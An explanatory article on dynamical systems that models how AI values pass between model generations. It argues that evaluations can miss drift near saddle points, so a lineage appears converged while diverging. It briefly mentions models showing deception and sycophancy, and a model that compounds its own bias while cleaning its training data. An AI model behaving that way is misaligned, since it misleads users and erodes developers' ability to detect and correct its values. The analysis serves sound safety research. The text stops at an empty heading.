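# Slow passage near saddle points and the appearance of value convergence across AI generations

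## What would it mean for AI values to converge, and what is a saddle point?

In the mathematics of repeated processes, a saddle point is a resting state that attracts the process from some directions and repels it in others. A process that comes close to one can stay nearby for many steps, as if it had settled, before it moves away. This matters for AI because developers now use existing models to help make new ones. If each system passes on some of its values (what it aims at and how it tends to treat people), then a line of AI systems is also a repeated process. Its values may settle, drift, or only look settled for a time.

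In a lineage of AI systems, each system, or generation, helps to train, select or align the next. If twenty generations in a row give the same results on every test of their values, those values may have converged, meaning that they come ever closer to some limit. Or the lineage may have passed close to a saddle point and begun to leave it in steps too small for the tests to detect.

### How models help to make their successors

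Some of this is already routine. Anthropic trains its Claude models to fit a constitution, a long document describing the values it wants them to have. In January 2026, Anthropic said that Claude uses this document to write training data, including sample conversations, and to rank possible responses, all of which can be used to train future versions of Claude. Rankings pass on values fairly directly, because a successor trained on them learns to produce the responses its predecessor preferred.

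Models have also begun to do alignment research on one another. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix alignment failures in an early checkpoint (a saved, unfinished version) of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions within 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's safety scores and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. The scores cover ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief), and Chen and colleagues warn that the result does not directly apply to alignment as a whole.

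### The generation map

Write x(n) for the values of generation n. The simplest description of a lineage is then a single rule:

x(n+1) = F(x(n))

The rule F, called the generation map, represents everything that happens between one generation and the next: the data the old model produces, the answers it prefers, the research it does, and what the human developers do. A fixed point is a set of values x\* that the map leaves unchanged, so F(x\*) = x\*. A generation's deviation is the difference between its values and that fixed point.

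It helps to begin with values that consist of one number, say a score for how much a model flatters its users. The University of Manchester's *Linearisation and equilibria*, a set of lecture notes, works out the simplest such map, x(n+1) = a·x(n) + b. As long as a is not 1, the only fixed point is x\* = b/(1 − a), and the deviation obeys

x(n) − x\* = aⁿ · (x(0) − x\*)

Each generation multiplies the deviation by a, so a is called the multiplier. If a = 0.5 and b = 1, the fixed point is 2, and a lineage that starts at 3 goes to 2.5, then 2.25, then 2.125. If a = 1.3 and b = −0.6, the fixed point is again 2, and a lineage that starts at exactly 2 stays there. But one that starts at 2.1 goes to 2.13, then 2.169, then about 2.22, and keeps moving away from 2. An observer who saw only a lineage that stayed at 2 could not tell which rule produced it.

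If the multiplier is negative, the values switch sides of the fixed point each generation. Whether they move closer to it or farther away depends on the multiplier's absolute value. If a is exactly 1 and b is not 0, there is no fixed point, and the values change by b every generation.

An example from Quintin Pope, in a research agenda from the GPT-4 period, illustrates what a multiplier above 1 could look like in practice. He imagined a model with a slight bias against some demographic group that cleans its own training data by removing texts it judges implausible. It removes slightly too many favourable texts about the group, so the next model, trained on what remains, has a stronger bias and removes more of them.

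An AI's values have many components, and each direction can have its own multiplier. In a made-up example, deviations near a fixed point halve with each generation in one direction (multiplier 0.5) and grow by 30% in another (multiplier 1.3). The lineage starts with a deviation of 1 in the shrinking direction and 0.000001 in the growing one. Its tests cannot detect deviations smaller than 0.01, their detection floor. A deviation of 0.1 in the growing direction counts as failure.

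After n generations the two deviations are 0.5ⁿ and 0.000001 × 1.3ⁿ. The shrinking deviation is 0.016 at generation 6, which the tests can still detect, and 0.008 at generation 7, which is too small for them to detect. Generation 26 is the twentieth in a row with no detected deviation. By then the growing deviation has increased more than nine-hundredfold, to about 0.0009, which is still less than a tenth of the detection floor.

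Close to a fixed point, most maps behave like multiplication. The Manchester notes replace F with its matrix of derivatives at the fixed point. The eigenvectors of that matrix are the directions that the map stretches or shrinks without turning, and the eigenvalues are the multipliers. If the multipliers are all different, any small deviation is a sum of pieces along these directions, and each piece grows or shrinks at its own rate. This approximation becomes unreliable once the lineage has moved some way from the fixed point.

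### Attractors, repelling points and saddles

In *Periodic Points and Lyapunov Exponent*, Knill sorts the fixed points of two-dimensional maps by the size of their two multipliers. He calls attractors "sinks" and repelling points "sources".

| Fixed point | Multipliers | What happens to a small deviation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractor (sink) | both below 1 in size | shrinks, whatever its direction | 0.5 and 0.8 |
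| Repelling point (source) | both above 1 in size | grows, whatever its direction | 1.3 and 2 |
| Saddle point | one below 1, one above 1 | shrinks in one direction, grows in the other | 0.5 and 1.3 |

A fixed point with many directions is a saddle point even if only one of them grows and the rest shrink. For example, a fixed point with a thousand multipliers of 0.5 and one of 1.3 is a saddle point, and the direction with multiplier 1.3 is its unstable direction. A University of Maryland table of equilibria for continuous-time processes classifies the saddle as "unstable, not repelling". This description helps explain why saddles are misleading, since a lineage that approaches one does get closer to it, for a while, in nearly every measurable respect.

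An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting values from which a lineage ends up at that attractor. *Attraction and Repulsion* (Stony Brook University, 2001) also requires an attractor to be Lyapunov stable, meaning that a process that starts close to it stays close on the way there. Two attractors have two basins, and saddle points typically lie on the boundary between them.

*First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017) gives a map with a saddle point between two attractors. With a step size of 0.3, the map takes (x, y) to (0.7x, 1.3y − 0.3y³). Its three fixed points are a saddle at (0, 0), with multipliers 0.7 and 1.3, and attractors at (0, 1) and (0, −1), each with multipliers 0.7 and 0.4. A lineage that starts with y = 0.000001 ends at (0, 1) and one that starts with y = −0.000001 ends at (0, −1), although the two are practically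 indistinguishable for many generations.

A ball on a mountain pass behaves similarly. The pass is the lowest point on the ridge between two peaks and the highest point on the path between two valleys. A ball released near the crest of the ridge rolls down toward the pass, slows, and then drops into one valley or the other. It comes to rest at the pass only if it is released exactly on the crest line.

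### The stable manifold

Every saddle point has a counterpart to the crest line, called the stable manifold, which is the set of starting values from which a lineage converges to the saddle. In the map that Lee and colleagues give, it contains the whole line y = 0, but it can also be curved. The lecture notes in the University of Bristol's *Applied Dynamical Systems* (2018) use the map that turns (x, y) into (x/2, 2y − 15x³/8), a saddle with multipliers 0.5 and 2, whose stable manifold is the curve y = x³. A lineage that starts at (1, 1) is on the curve and goes to (0.5, 0.125), then (0.25, 0.016), and on toward the saddle. If it starts at (1, 1.001) instead, its height above the curve doubles every generation, so after ten generations it is 1.024 above the curve and moving away from the saddle. For values, a curved stable manifold would mean that a lineage converges only if several traits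 stand in an exact relation to one another, and that no single trait has to be zero.

A trajectory converges to the saddle point only if it starts exactly on the stable manifold. In two dimensions this manifold is a curve, which has no area, and in three it is at most a surface, which has no volume. The same holds in any number of dimensions because the manifold always lacks at least one direction. Lee and colleagues point out that a starting point picked at random therefore has probability zero of landing on it.

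That is clear close to the saddle, where the map is nearly linear. It is harder to show that the zero-volume set near the saddle does not come from a large region further away. The proof works backward from the fact that any lineage that converges to the saddle must, from some generation on, lie in a thin sheet around it. The generation before that lay in the set of values that F sends into the sheet. If F never flattens a whole region onto something thin, that earlier set also has zero volume, and so does the one before it. Combining these sets over every possible number of generations still gives zero volume. Lee and colleagues needed the map's derivative to be invertible everywhere. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (Musat and Boumal, 2025) requires this only at almost all points. Both papers are about optimisation algorithms, but the theorem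 holds for any smooth rule of the form x(n+1) = F(x(n)) that meets the condition.

The condition excludes a relevant case, in which developers have a correction that resets the growing component to exactly zero for a whole range of values. F would then flatten that range, and a large set of lineages could converge to a saddle. Without such a correction, a lineage converges to a saddle only if its starting values are exactly right, and even the smallest transmission noise (random differences between the values the map would pass on and those the successor gets) would prevent it. A lineage can pass close to a saddle without that precision. The time it stays nearby, called the escape time, grows logarithmically as the initial deviation in the unstable direction shrinks.

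### Three claims about a lineage that looks settled

"The values have converged" can express at least three claims, and people who agree on one may disagree on the others.

In the weakest sense, convergence means only that the tests show no change. The tests can miss a deviation because it is below the detection floor, as in the made-up lineage at generation 26, or because it lies in a direction that no test covers. Anthropic acknowledges the second problem in its work on automated alignment research, noting that some failures may be so rare or so new that no benchmark exists for them, and that audits that simulate adversarial conversations are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

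A stronger claim is that the values have stopped changing, meaning the lineage is at a fixed point. This is false for the made-up lineage at generation 26, even after twenty clean results.

A still stronger claim, and one of a different kind, is that the values would return if something disturbed them. Only this claim is about stability. It depends on what the map would do to values close to the lineage's own, which the lineage does not actually have. The ball at rest on top of the pass has stopped moving, but a slight push will send it into a valley. Conversely, a lineage well inside a basin may still be changing a good deal from one generation to the next, yet it would come back from any small disturbance.

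Values can also stop changing without being stable if each model copies its predecessor perfectly. Every multiplier is then exactly 1, every set of values is a fixed point, and a disturbance neither grows nor fades. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave a first model some persona or belief, trained each later model on text its predecessor had generated, and found that further rounds mostly made little difference. Such a lineage keeps whatever traits it starts with, good or bad.

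Stability does not make values good either. The definition of an attractor does not refer to what the values are, and in the map from Lee and colleagues the upper and lower attractors are equally stable. Suppose each generation judges flattering answers to be better and trains its successor accordingly, with a multiplier of 0.5 around a high level of flattery. If developers correct one generation and then leave the lineage alone, only about 3% of their correction remains after five generations, because the high level of flattery is stable. Whether human values have their own basin of attraction is a separate and contested question. Pope similarly distinguishes a model's ability to satisfy human preferences in a single interaction from its ability to keep doing so over many rounds of retraining. Tests of present behaviour mainly provide evidence about the first ability.

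### What the model assumes

All of this assumes that values have coordinates, so that a generation is a list of numbers and "small deviation" means something. Chen and colleagues assign coordinates in a limited way when they score a model on ten failures, using three to five benchmarks for each. A smooth change of coordinates alters the numerical size of a deviation, and with it the detection floor, but not the multipliers at a fixed point. Missing coordinates are a more serious problem, because if an unlisted trait affects how a model trains its successor, two generations with identical lists can have different successors, and F is no longer a well-defined rule.

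The mathematical model also assumes that one generation largely determines the next. In the one-number map a·x(n) + b, the first term is what a generation inherits, and the second is everything that stays the same from one generation to the next, such as a written constitution. If a were 0, every generation would start afresh from b. The current value of a is unknown. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, up from none in February, and was involved in about 90% of the work, all under human supervision. These figures measure labour, and an AI could do most of the engineering while passing on very little of its values, or do little of the engineering while passing on most of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes clear that no AI yet designs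 its successor with full autonomy, so the mathematical model describes a possible future better than the present.

Finally, a fixed point is only a useful concept if F stays the same or changes slowly, and developers do revise their methods. Anthropic significantly changed its safety training after an assessment of the Claude 4 models during training revealed misaligned behaviour in agents and greater susceptibility to jailbreaks. A revision that large replaces one generation map with another, which may have different fixed points and multipliers. Dependence on older generations is easier to handle. If a successor learns from its last two predecessors, x(n) can list the values of both.

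## How long does a lineage stay near a saddle?

If the generation map doesn't change, the length of the stay follows from three numbers: the initial deviation d in the unstable direction, the multiplier m in that direction, and the level L at which the stay counts as over.

### The escape time

After n generations the deviation is d·mⁿ. The lineage escapes when this reaches L:

d · mⁿ = L

Dividing by d gives mⁿ = L/d. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n·ln(m) = ln(L/d), and so

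n = ln(L/d) / ln(m)

The first whole generation at or after this n is the one in which the deviation has reached L.

The length of the stay depends on the initial deviation d only through a logarithm. Making d ten times smaller makes L/d ten times larger, which adds ln(10) to the numerator and ln(10)/ln(m) generations to the stay. For m = 1.3, that is 2.303/0.262, or about 8.8 generations. The addition is the same whether d falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 or from a billionth to a ten-billionth, because a deviation that grows by 30% per generation always takes about 8.8 generations to grow tenfold.

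Developers who made the first generation's values a thousand times more accurate would therefore gain only about 26 generations.

The table follows the made-up lineage from the previous section (multipliers 0.5 and 1.3, detection floor 0.01, failure at 0.1) until it fails. The total deviation is the lineage's distance from the saddle, the square root of the sum of the two squared deviations.

| Generation | Shrinking deviation | Growing deviation | Total deviation | What the tests find |
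|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.000001 | 1 | a deviation |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.000005 | 0.016 | a deviation |
| 7 | 0.0078 | 0.000006 | 0.0078 | nothing |
| 15 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 | 0.00006 | nothing |
| 26 | below 0.0000001 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | nothing |
| 35 | below 0.0000001 | 0.0097 | 0.0097 | nothing |
| 36 | below 0.0000001 | 0.013 | 0.013 | a deviation |
| 44 | below 0.0000001 | 0.103 | 0.103 | failure |

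The lineage is closest to the saddle at generation 15, the first in which the growing deviation is larger than the shrinking one. It looks converged for 29 generations, from 7 to 35, although it is moving away from the saddle for the last 20. The growing deviation increases by 30% per generation throughout, and at generation 36 it becomes large enough for the tests to detect.

The time between detection and failure is ln(0.1/0.01)/ln(1.3), which is 8.8 again, so eight or nine whole generations. The initial deviation does not appear in this expression. A smaller start lengthens the quiet period and leaves the warning time as it was:

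| Initial growing deviation | Generations that look converged | Growing deviation detected | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.000001 | 29 | 36 | 44 |
| 0.000000001 | 55 | 62 | 71 |
| 0.000000000001 | 81 | 88 | 97 |

Tests give no more warning for a lineage with 81 clean generations than for one with 29. More sensitive tests would give more warning, but the gain is also logarithmic, so a detection floor ten times lower adds 8.8 generations.

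### Curved stable manifolds

So far d has been a distance along a straight axis, which is correct only if the stable manifold is straight. Usually the manifold is curved, like y = x³ in the earlier example. In the formula, d should be the distance from the manifold, which can be very different from the size of any one trait.

The chapter *Comments on the Stable Manifold Theorem* works through a case in continuous time, where x′ and y′ are the rates at which x and y change:

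x′ = −x
y′ = y + x²

Here x dies away by itself, while y grows by itself and also gets a push of size x² from x. The solution for a process that starts at (x₀, y₀) is

x(t) = x₀·e⁻ᵗ
y(t) = (y₀ + x₀²/3)·eᵗ − (x₀²/3)·e⁻²ᵗ

The first term of y(t) grows without limit unless its bracket is zero. The process therefore converges to the saddle at (0, 0) only if y₀ = −x₀²/3, and the stable manifold is the parabola y = −x²/3.

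Let h = y + x²/3, the height above the parabola. Its rate of change is (y + x²) − 2x²/3, which equals h. So h grows exactly exponentially, whatever the value of x, by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time. It reaches level L after time ln(L/h₀), where h₀ is the initial height. This is the same formula as before, with h₀ in place of d.

Two starting points show how much this matters. At (1, 0) the growing trait y is already at its saddle value of zero, but the height above the parabola is 1/3, and y reaches 0.86 after one unit of time. At (1, −0.333) y is a third of a unit from its saddle value, but the height is only 0.00033. From there y goes to −0.044, then −0.004, then 0.006, and only gets close to 1 at time 8. Measuring only y would wrongly suggest that a lineage starting at the first point would stay near the saddle much longer.

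Something similar could happen if developers reset a growing trait to zero in one generation while another trait, which they expect to fade, is still large. The fading trait would push the growing one off zero again before disappearing.

The chapter then proves that every planar saddle has such a curve, provided that the nonlinear part of the process has continuous derivatives that vanish at the saddle. A process that starts close to the saddle but off the curve cannot stay close. The proof also shows where the curve lies. The growing component stays bounded only if its starting value cancels all the pushes it will ever receive, with later pushes discounted because they have less time to grow. In the example, the push at time s is x₀²·e⁻²ˢ and the discount factor is e⁻ˢ. Over all future times, the discounted pushes add up to x₀²/3, so y has to start at −x₀²/3.

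### What linearisation guarantees

The escape formula treats the map near the saddle as plain multiplication, which the Grobman–Hartman theorem partly justifies. *On a differentiable linearization theorem of Philip Hartman* (Newhouse, 2015) states that the theorem covers smooth, invertible maps near a fixed point where no multiplier has size exactly 1. Close to the fixed point, a continuous change of coordinates turns such a map into its linear part, so the overall pattern of approach and departure is the same as for the linear map.

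The theorem does not bound the error in the escape time, because a merely continuous change of coordinates can stretch small distances by an unlimited factor. If the change of coordinates and its inverse also have continuous derivatives, they alter small distances by at most a constant factor. At m = 1.3, a factor-of-2 error in distance shifts the escape time by only 2.6 generations.

*Complete characterization of planar $C^1$ linearizability and optimal conjugacy regularity* (Tong and Li, 2026) establishes when such a smooth change of coordinates is certain to exist for maps with two directions. Let ω(t) be a bound on how much the map's derivative can differ between two points a distance t apart. At a saddle, the condition is that the integral of ω(t)/t from 0 to 1 is finite. If it is infinite, then for every pair of saddle multipliers there is some map within the bound that no smooth change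 of coordinates makes linear. The condition is mild, since every map with continuous second derivatives has ω(t) proportional to t and therefore meets it.

With three directions, the linear formula can fail even for a simple polynomial map. Newhouse gives an example due to Hartman, which takes (x, y, z) to (ax, b(y + εxz), cz), where ε ≠ 0, a > b > 1 > c > 0 and b = ac. If a = 2.6, b = 1.3 and c = 0.5, the product xz grows by a factor of 2.6 × 0.5 = 1.3 per generation, the same rate as y in the linear formula, and adds to y every generation. After n generations y is 1.3ⁿ·(y₀ + n·ε·x₀·z₀), whereas the linear formula gives 1.3ⁿ·y₀. The extra term, which grows with n, makes y escape sooner than the formula predicts, although x, with its multiplier of 2.6, would usually have ended the stay already. If b is not exactly ac, a quadratic change of coordinates removes the problem.

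Tong and Li show that when a multiplier has size exactly 1, no amount of smoothness guarantees even a continuous linearisation. The one-dimensional map that takes x to x + x³ has multiplier 1 at zero. Its linear part leaves a deviation unchanged, but under the full map the deviation grows, so slowly at first that the logarithmic formula does not apply.

Linearisation also does not describe what happens far from the saddle. The map from Lee and colleagues, in which y goes to 1.3y − 0.3y³, shows roughly how far the approximation holds. Starting from 0.000001, y reaches 0.1 at generation 44, as the formula predicts, because the cubic term is still tiny. It reaches 0.9 at generation 55, where the formula predicts 53, and then approaches the attractor at 1 without ever reaching it. In this map, then, the formula works for the long stay near the saddle and the start of the departure, but it cannot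 predict where the lineage ends up.

### Bounds for nonlinear maps

*Characterizing Long Transients in Consumer–Resource Systems With Group Defense* (Arroyo-Esquivel, Hastings and Baskett, 2022) derives the same kind of escape time for a nonlinear map from ecology. In the model, a consumer eats a resource that is better protected when it is dense, as kelp is against sea urchins. A state with plentiful resource and no consumers can be a saddle, because a few consumers added to it will multiply. If the consumers start at a small density ε and the resource starts ε below its carrying capacity, the resource begins to decline after a time of order ln(1/ε)/ln(λ), where λ is the consumers' multiplier. This estimate was reasonably close in simulations over many orders of magnitude of ε.

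Two of their simulations differ only in how efficiently consumers turn food into offspring. Their formula for λ gives a multiplier of about 1.02 in the first and 1.23 in the second. Starting with a tenth as many consumers therefore adds about 96 time steps in the first and 11 in the second.

Optimisation theory has more explicit bounds. Gradient descent searches for a minimum of a function f by repeatedly stepping downhill, x(k+1) = x(k) − α∇f(x(k)), where α is the step size and ∇f is the gradient, which points uphill. This rule has the same form as the generation map. At a saddle of f, its multipliers are 1 − αλ, where the λ are now the curvatures of f, the eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives. A direction in which f curves downward has a negative λ, so its multiplier is above 1.

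*Exit Time Analysis for Approximations of Gradient Descent Trajectories Around Saddle Points* (Dixit, Gürbüzbalaban and Bajwa, 2020) bounds the number of steps gradient descent takes to leave a small ball of radius ε around a saddle when it starts on the ball's surface. The bound assumes that the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, that the second derivatives change at a rate of at most M, and that every curvature at the saddle is larger than some β in absolute value. The step size can be at most 1/L.

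Their simpler argument deals with a saddle that has one unstable direction. At each step the component u in that direction grows by a factor of at least 1 + αβ, while the nonlinear part of f can take away at most αMε²/2. Growth wins from the first step if, for some ρ between 0 and 1,

u(0) ≥ Mε² / (2β(1 − ρ))

From then on u grows by a factor of at least 1 + ραβ per step, and gradient descent leaves the ball within about

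ln(2γβ(1 − ρ)/(Mε)) / ln(1 + ραβ)

steps. Here γ, which is at most 1, is the part of the deviation that points in the unstable direction at the exit, as a fraction of its length. This is the escape formula again. The level is γε, the initial deviation is the smallest one that the condition permits, and the multiplier is a little lower to allow for the nonlinearity.

For the made-up values α = M = 1, β = 0.3, ρ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, any start with u of at least 0.00033 leaves the ball within 25 steps. A linear map with multiplier 1.3 would need 13, so the bound is loose by a factor of about two.

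The condition on u(0) matters more than the looseness, because it excludes the starts that produce very long stays. The made-up lineage, for example, starts at u = 0.000001, far below 0.00033, so the argument gives no bound for it. The argument could not give one, because a curved stable manifold can be at a height proportional to ε² at the edge of the ball (ε²/3 for the parabola above), so a start with a tiny u might be on the manifold and never leave.

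The main theorem of Dixit and colleagues allows several unstable directions, but it requires f to equal its Taylor series near the saddle and uses the largest permitted step size. For a small enough ball, the exit time is at most of order ln(δ/(εn)), where n is the number of dimensions and δ is the smallest gap between groups of similar curvatures. Again the start must not be too close to the stable directions: the unstable part of the initial deviation, squared and taken as a share of the whole, must exceed a threshold. That threshold is at least of order εn/δ, so exceeding εn/δ may not be enough. The theorem covers only first-order approximations of the trajectories, although Dixit and colleagues report that their later work bounds the error.

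They also ran simulations on phase retrieval, the problem of reconstructing a signal from measurements that lose its sign or phase. In one problem with ten unknowns, run at a tenth of the largest step size, a start with an unstable share of 0.2% first left the ball at step 38, while a start with a share of 99.8% left at step 1. In another problem with ten unknowns, run at the largest step size, the corresponding exits were at steps 7 and 1.

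For a lineage of AI systems, these results support the logarithmic formula well beyond exactly linear maps. They do not set a maximum time near the saddle, because that would require a minimum initial distance from the stable manifold, which tests with a detection limit of 0.01 cannot establish.

### A saddle in a beetle population

Biologists have seen what looks like a slow passage near a saddle in the laboratory. In *Moving toward an unstable equilibrium* (1998), Cushing, Dennis and colleagues reanalysed David Jillson's experiment on the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*, published in 1980. Jillson started four identical cultures, each with 75 small larvae and 30 adults in 20 grams of flour and yeast. He kept them in the dark at 33°C for 70 weeks. Every two weeks he counted the larvae, pupae and adults and moved them to fresh food.

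The cultures started the same way and were kept under the same conditions, but they behaved differently. In replicate 13, the numbers of larvae and pupae swung widely. In replicate 20, they stayed low and fairly steady from week 10 until about week 40. Then, with no change in treatment, they began to swing too, and the swings became about as large as those in replicate 13.

Cushing and colleagues fitted a model that tracks the numbers of larvae, pupae and adults at each time step. Adults produce larvae, which become pupae and then adults. Larvae and adults eat eggs, and adults also eat pupae. The fitted model has an equilibrium at 30.6 larvae, 15.9 pupae and 57.2 adults, with multipliers of −1.76, −0.07 and 0.80 per two weeks, so it is a saddle with one unstable direction. Because the multiplier in that direction is negative, the population jumps from one side of the equilibrium to the other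 at each count, ending up 76% further away each time. The model's attractor is a cycle in which the population has about 266 larvae and no pupae at one count, then no larvae and about 138 pupae at the next.

To check whether replicate 20 had passed a saddle, Cushing and colleagues calculated the population's distance from the equilibrium at every count, along with the sine of the angle between its latest movement and the unstable direction. The sine is near 0 when the population moves along that direction. In replicate 20, the distance fell from week 10 while the sine stayed mostly high. Shortly before week 40, the distance began to rise and the sine dropped from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A population that approaches a saddle along its stable manifold and leaves along the unstable direction would be expected to show this pattern. Replicate 13 showed it only in the first 12 weeks.

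This is good evidence for a saddle but not a clean test of the escape formula. The model was not tuned to reproduce the long plateau, since the fit minimised errors in predicting each count from the previous one. But it was fitted to the same four cultures it is used to explain, and the detailed comparison is between two of them. Cushing and colleagues also think that a random disturbance put replicate 20 back near the stable manifold after it had already passed the saddle once by week 10.

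The formula suggests that luck played a larger part than that. Over the 15 counts from week 10 to week 40, a multiplier of 1.76 would enlarge a deviation nearly 5,000 times. For growth alone to explain the stay, the culture would have had to start within a small fraction of one larva of the stable manifold. Either later random disturbances happened to push the culture back toward the manifold, or the true multiplier was smaller than the fitted one.

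In *Transient phenomena in ecology*, Hastings, Abbott and colleagues (2018) call this kind of passage a "crawl-by". They describe long transients as states that seem stable for a long time and then change comparatively quickly. One of their examples is a beetle population that switched from almost constant numbers to large oscillations.

They stress that such a switch may have no recent cause, because the conditions need not have changed. The same is true of the made-up lineage. Developers who detected the deviation at generation 36 would naturally ask what had gone wrong in training that generation or the one before, but they would find nothing, because every generation since the first had been trained the same way.

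## What shortens or lengthens the stay?

The escape formula assumes that each generation receives exactly the values given by the map, and that the deviation in the unstable direction grows by the same factor each generation. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly for AI systems, and departures from them can greatly change the length of the stay. With a little transmission noise, the made-up lineage would fail around generation 26 instead of 44. Under a different growth law, it could remain near its fixed point for millions of steps.

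### Transmission noise

Let y(n) be the deviation in the unstable direction and m its multiplier. With noise, the rule becomes

y(n+1) = m·y(n) + s·z(n)

where s is the typical size of the error in one transmission and the z(n) are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Applying the rule n times gives

y(n) = mⁿ · [y(0) + s·z(0)/m + s·z(1)/m² + … + s·z(n−1)/mⁿ]

The whole bracket acts as the initial deviation. The variances of independent errors add, so the random part of the bracket has variance s²·(1/m² + 1/m⁴ + …), which approaches s²/(m² − 1). Even a lineage that starts exactly at the saddle therefore behaves as if it had started about s/√(m² − 1) away from it.

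Suppose the made-up lineage has noise of 0.0001. At m = 1.3, its effective start is 0.00012, 120 times its true start of 0.000001. The growing deviation then takes about 17 generations to reach the detection floor of 0.01, instead of 36 without noise. At m = 1.05, the effective start is larger, 0.00031, but growth is so much slower that detection takes about 71 generations.

Early errors matter most because later ones have less time to grow. At m = 1.3, the first five transmissions contribute 93% of the variance in the bracket, so the direction in which the lineage will leave the saddle is mostly determined by generation 5. The tests detect nothing for another dozen generations. At m = 1.05, the same share of the variance takes 27 transmissions to accumulate.

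Once noise sets the effective start, making the first generation more exact does almost nothing to lengthen the stay. Developers would have to make transmission more exact, and the gain is again logarithmic, with each tenfold reduction in noise adding 8.8 generations. Noise in the shrinking direction hardly matters. It keeps the deviation in that direction from vanishing, but the deviation stays at around 0.000115, far below the detection floor.

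Yuri Kifer established the general law for continuous time in 1981, and Bakhtin (2018) summarises it in *Exit asymptotics for small diffusion about an unstable equilibrium*. The exit time divided by ln(1/ε)/λ tends to 1 as the noise size ε goes to zero, where λ is the growth rate in the fastest-growing direction (for a map, the logarithm of the multiplier). The process leaves along that direction, even if there are several unstable directions.

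Bakhtin refined this for noise that is equally strong in all directions. If the process starts on the stable manifold, the exit time minus ln(1/ε)/λ converges to

h − ln(σ|N|)/λ

where N is a standard normal variable, h allows for the journey from the saddle's neighbourhood to the exit, and σ depends on the starting point. The sign of N determines the side on which the process leaves, and each side has probability one half. For a start at the saddle itself, σ is 1/√(2λ). This is the same correction as 1/√(m² − 1) above, since m² − 1 is close to 2λ when growth is slow. Less noise shifts the whole distribution of exit times later but does not make it any wider.

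### How rare are very long stays?

A noisy lineage can still stay much longer than usual if its random errors happen to cancel. To remain undetected at generation n, the made-up lineage needs an effective start smaller than 0.01/1.3ⁿ. The normal distribution is nearly flat near zero, so the probability of such a small start is roughly proportional to this limit and falls by a factor of 1.3 each generation. With noise of 0.0001, about 9% of such lineages are still undetected at generation 25, 0.9% at generation 34 and 0.08% at generation 43.

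The noiseless lineage went undetected through generation 35, but a noisy one has only a 0.7% chance of doing so. A long record without a detection is therefore some evidence against a saddle with these multipliers, if developers know roughly how large the noise is.

The same reasoning gives the probability of a stay at least a times as long as the typical exit time, ln(1/s)/ln(m), for any a > 1. If n is the length of that stay in generations, then mⁿ = (1/s)ᵃ, so the size of the effective start must be at most of order sᵃ. Its typical size is of order s, so the probability is of order sᵃ/s = s^(a−1).

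*Tails of exit times from unstable equilibria on the line* (Bakhtin and Pajor-Gyulai, 2019) proves this for smooth one-dimensional processes in continuous time, including nonlinear ones. The proof covers processes that start no farther from the unstable point than about the size of the noise. With noise of 0.0001, a stay more than twice the typical length has a probability of order 0.0001, and one more than three times the typical length, of order 0.00000001. Long stays are even rarer when the starting distance is much larger than the noise.

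They also show that long stays are memoryless. Once a process has stayed unusually long, its remaining time follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, regardless of how long it has already stayed. In their proof, if a process has not yet exited, its position is close to uniformly distributed within a small interval around the unstable point. One unit of time stretches this distribution by a factor of e^λ, so a fraction e^(−λ) of it remains inside, and the survivors are again uniformly distributed. For the made-up lineage, this means that after a long quiet period, about 23% of the surviving lineages become detectable in each generation, regardless of how long their records are.

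Additional unstable directions make long stays rarer, because the errors have to cancel in all of them at once. Bakhtin and Chen (2019), in *Long Exit Times Near a Repelling Equilibrium*, prove that the exponent a − 1 then becomes a sum over the directions,

(a − 1) + (a·λ₂/λ₁ − 1) + (a·λ₃/λ₁ − 1) + …

without any terms that are negative. Here λ₁ is the largest growth rate. If a second direction grows at three quarters of that rate, a stay of twice the typical length has exponent 1.5 instead of 1, so at noise of 0.0001 its probability falls from order one in ten thousand to order one in a million. The theorem covers points that repel in every direction, with a different growth rate in each. For saddles, Bakhtin and Chen cite earlier work by Mikami showing that the probability still falls as a power of the noise, but with only upper and lower bounds on the power.

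The noise level affects the length of a stay much more near an attractor than near a saddle. With noise of size ε, escaping from an attractor takes a time of order exp(c/ε²), where c depends on how hard it is to climb out of the basin. Halving the noise would raise this time to its fourth power, but would add only 2.6 generations to a stay near a saddle with multiplier 1.3.

### Flat unstable points

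So far, growth has been proportional to the deviation. If it is proportional to the square of the deviation instead, it almost stops when the deviation is small:

dy/dt = r·y²

Under this rule, 1/y falls by r in each unit of time, so the deviation takes (1/d − 1/L)/r to grow from d to a level L. For small d this is about 1/(r·d), so halving the initial deviation roughly doubles the stay instead of adding a fixed number of generations.

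Such a point has a multiplier of exactly 1, so it is not a saddle as defined earlier, though it is still unstable. The table compares three growth laws at r = 0.262, the natural logarithm of 1.3. The cubic law is the continuous-time counterpart of the map x + x³ from the previous section.

| Growth rate of y | Steps from 0.000001 to 0.01, no noise | Order of escape time with noise ε |
|---|---|---|
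| r·y | 35 | ln(1/ε) |
| r·y² | 3.8 million | ε^(−2/3) |
| r·y³ | 1.9 trillion | 1/ε |

The last column comes from *Weak noise and non-hyperbolic unstable fixed points* (Giacomin and Merle, 2015). Noise shortens flat stays far more than ordinary ones because it dominates in a larger region around the fixed point. Under quadratic growth, this region's width is of order ε^(2/3). With r = 0.262 and noise of 0.0001, the stay shortens from 3.8 million steps to on the order of a thousand.

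The escape time is also less predictable at a flat point than at an ordinary saddle. Giacomin and Merle show that, as the noise shrinks, the escape time from a flat point remains random to leading order, so its spread grows along with its average. At an ordinary saddle, the random part becomes a negligible share of the total.

Under quadratic growth, a negative deviation moves toward the fixed point and a positive one moves away. A lineage can therefore approach the fixed point from the negative side, while every test shows slow improvement, until noise pushes it to the positive side and it starts to move away.

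### Rare behaviours in reinforcement learning

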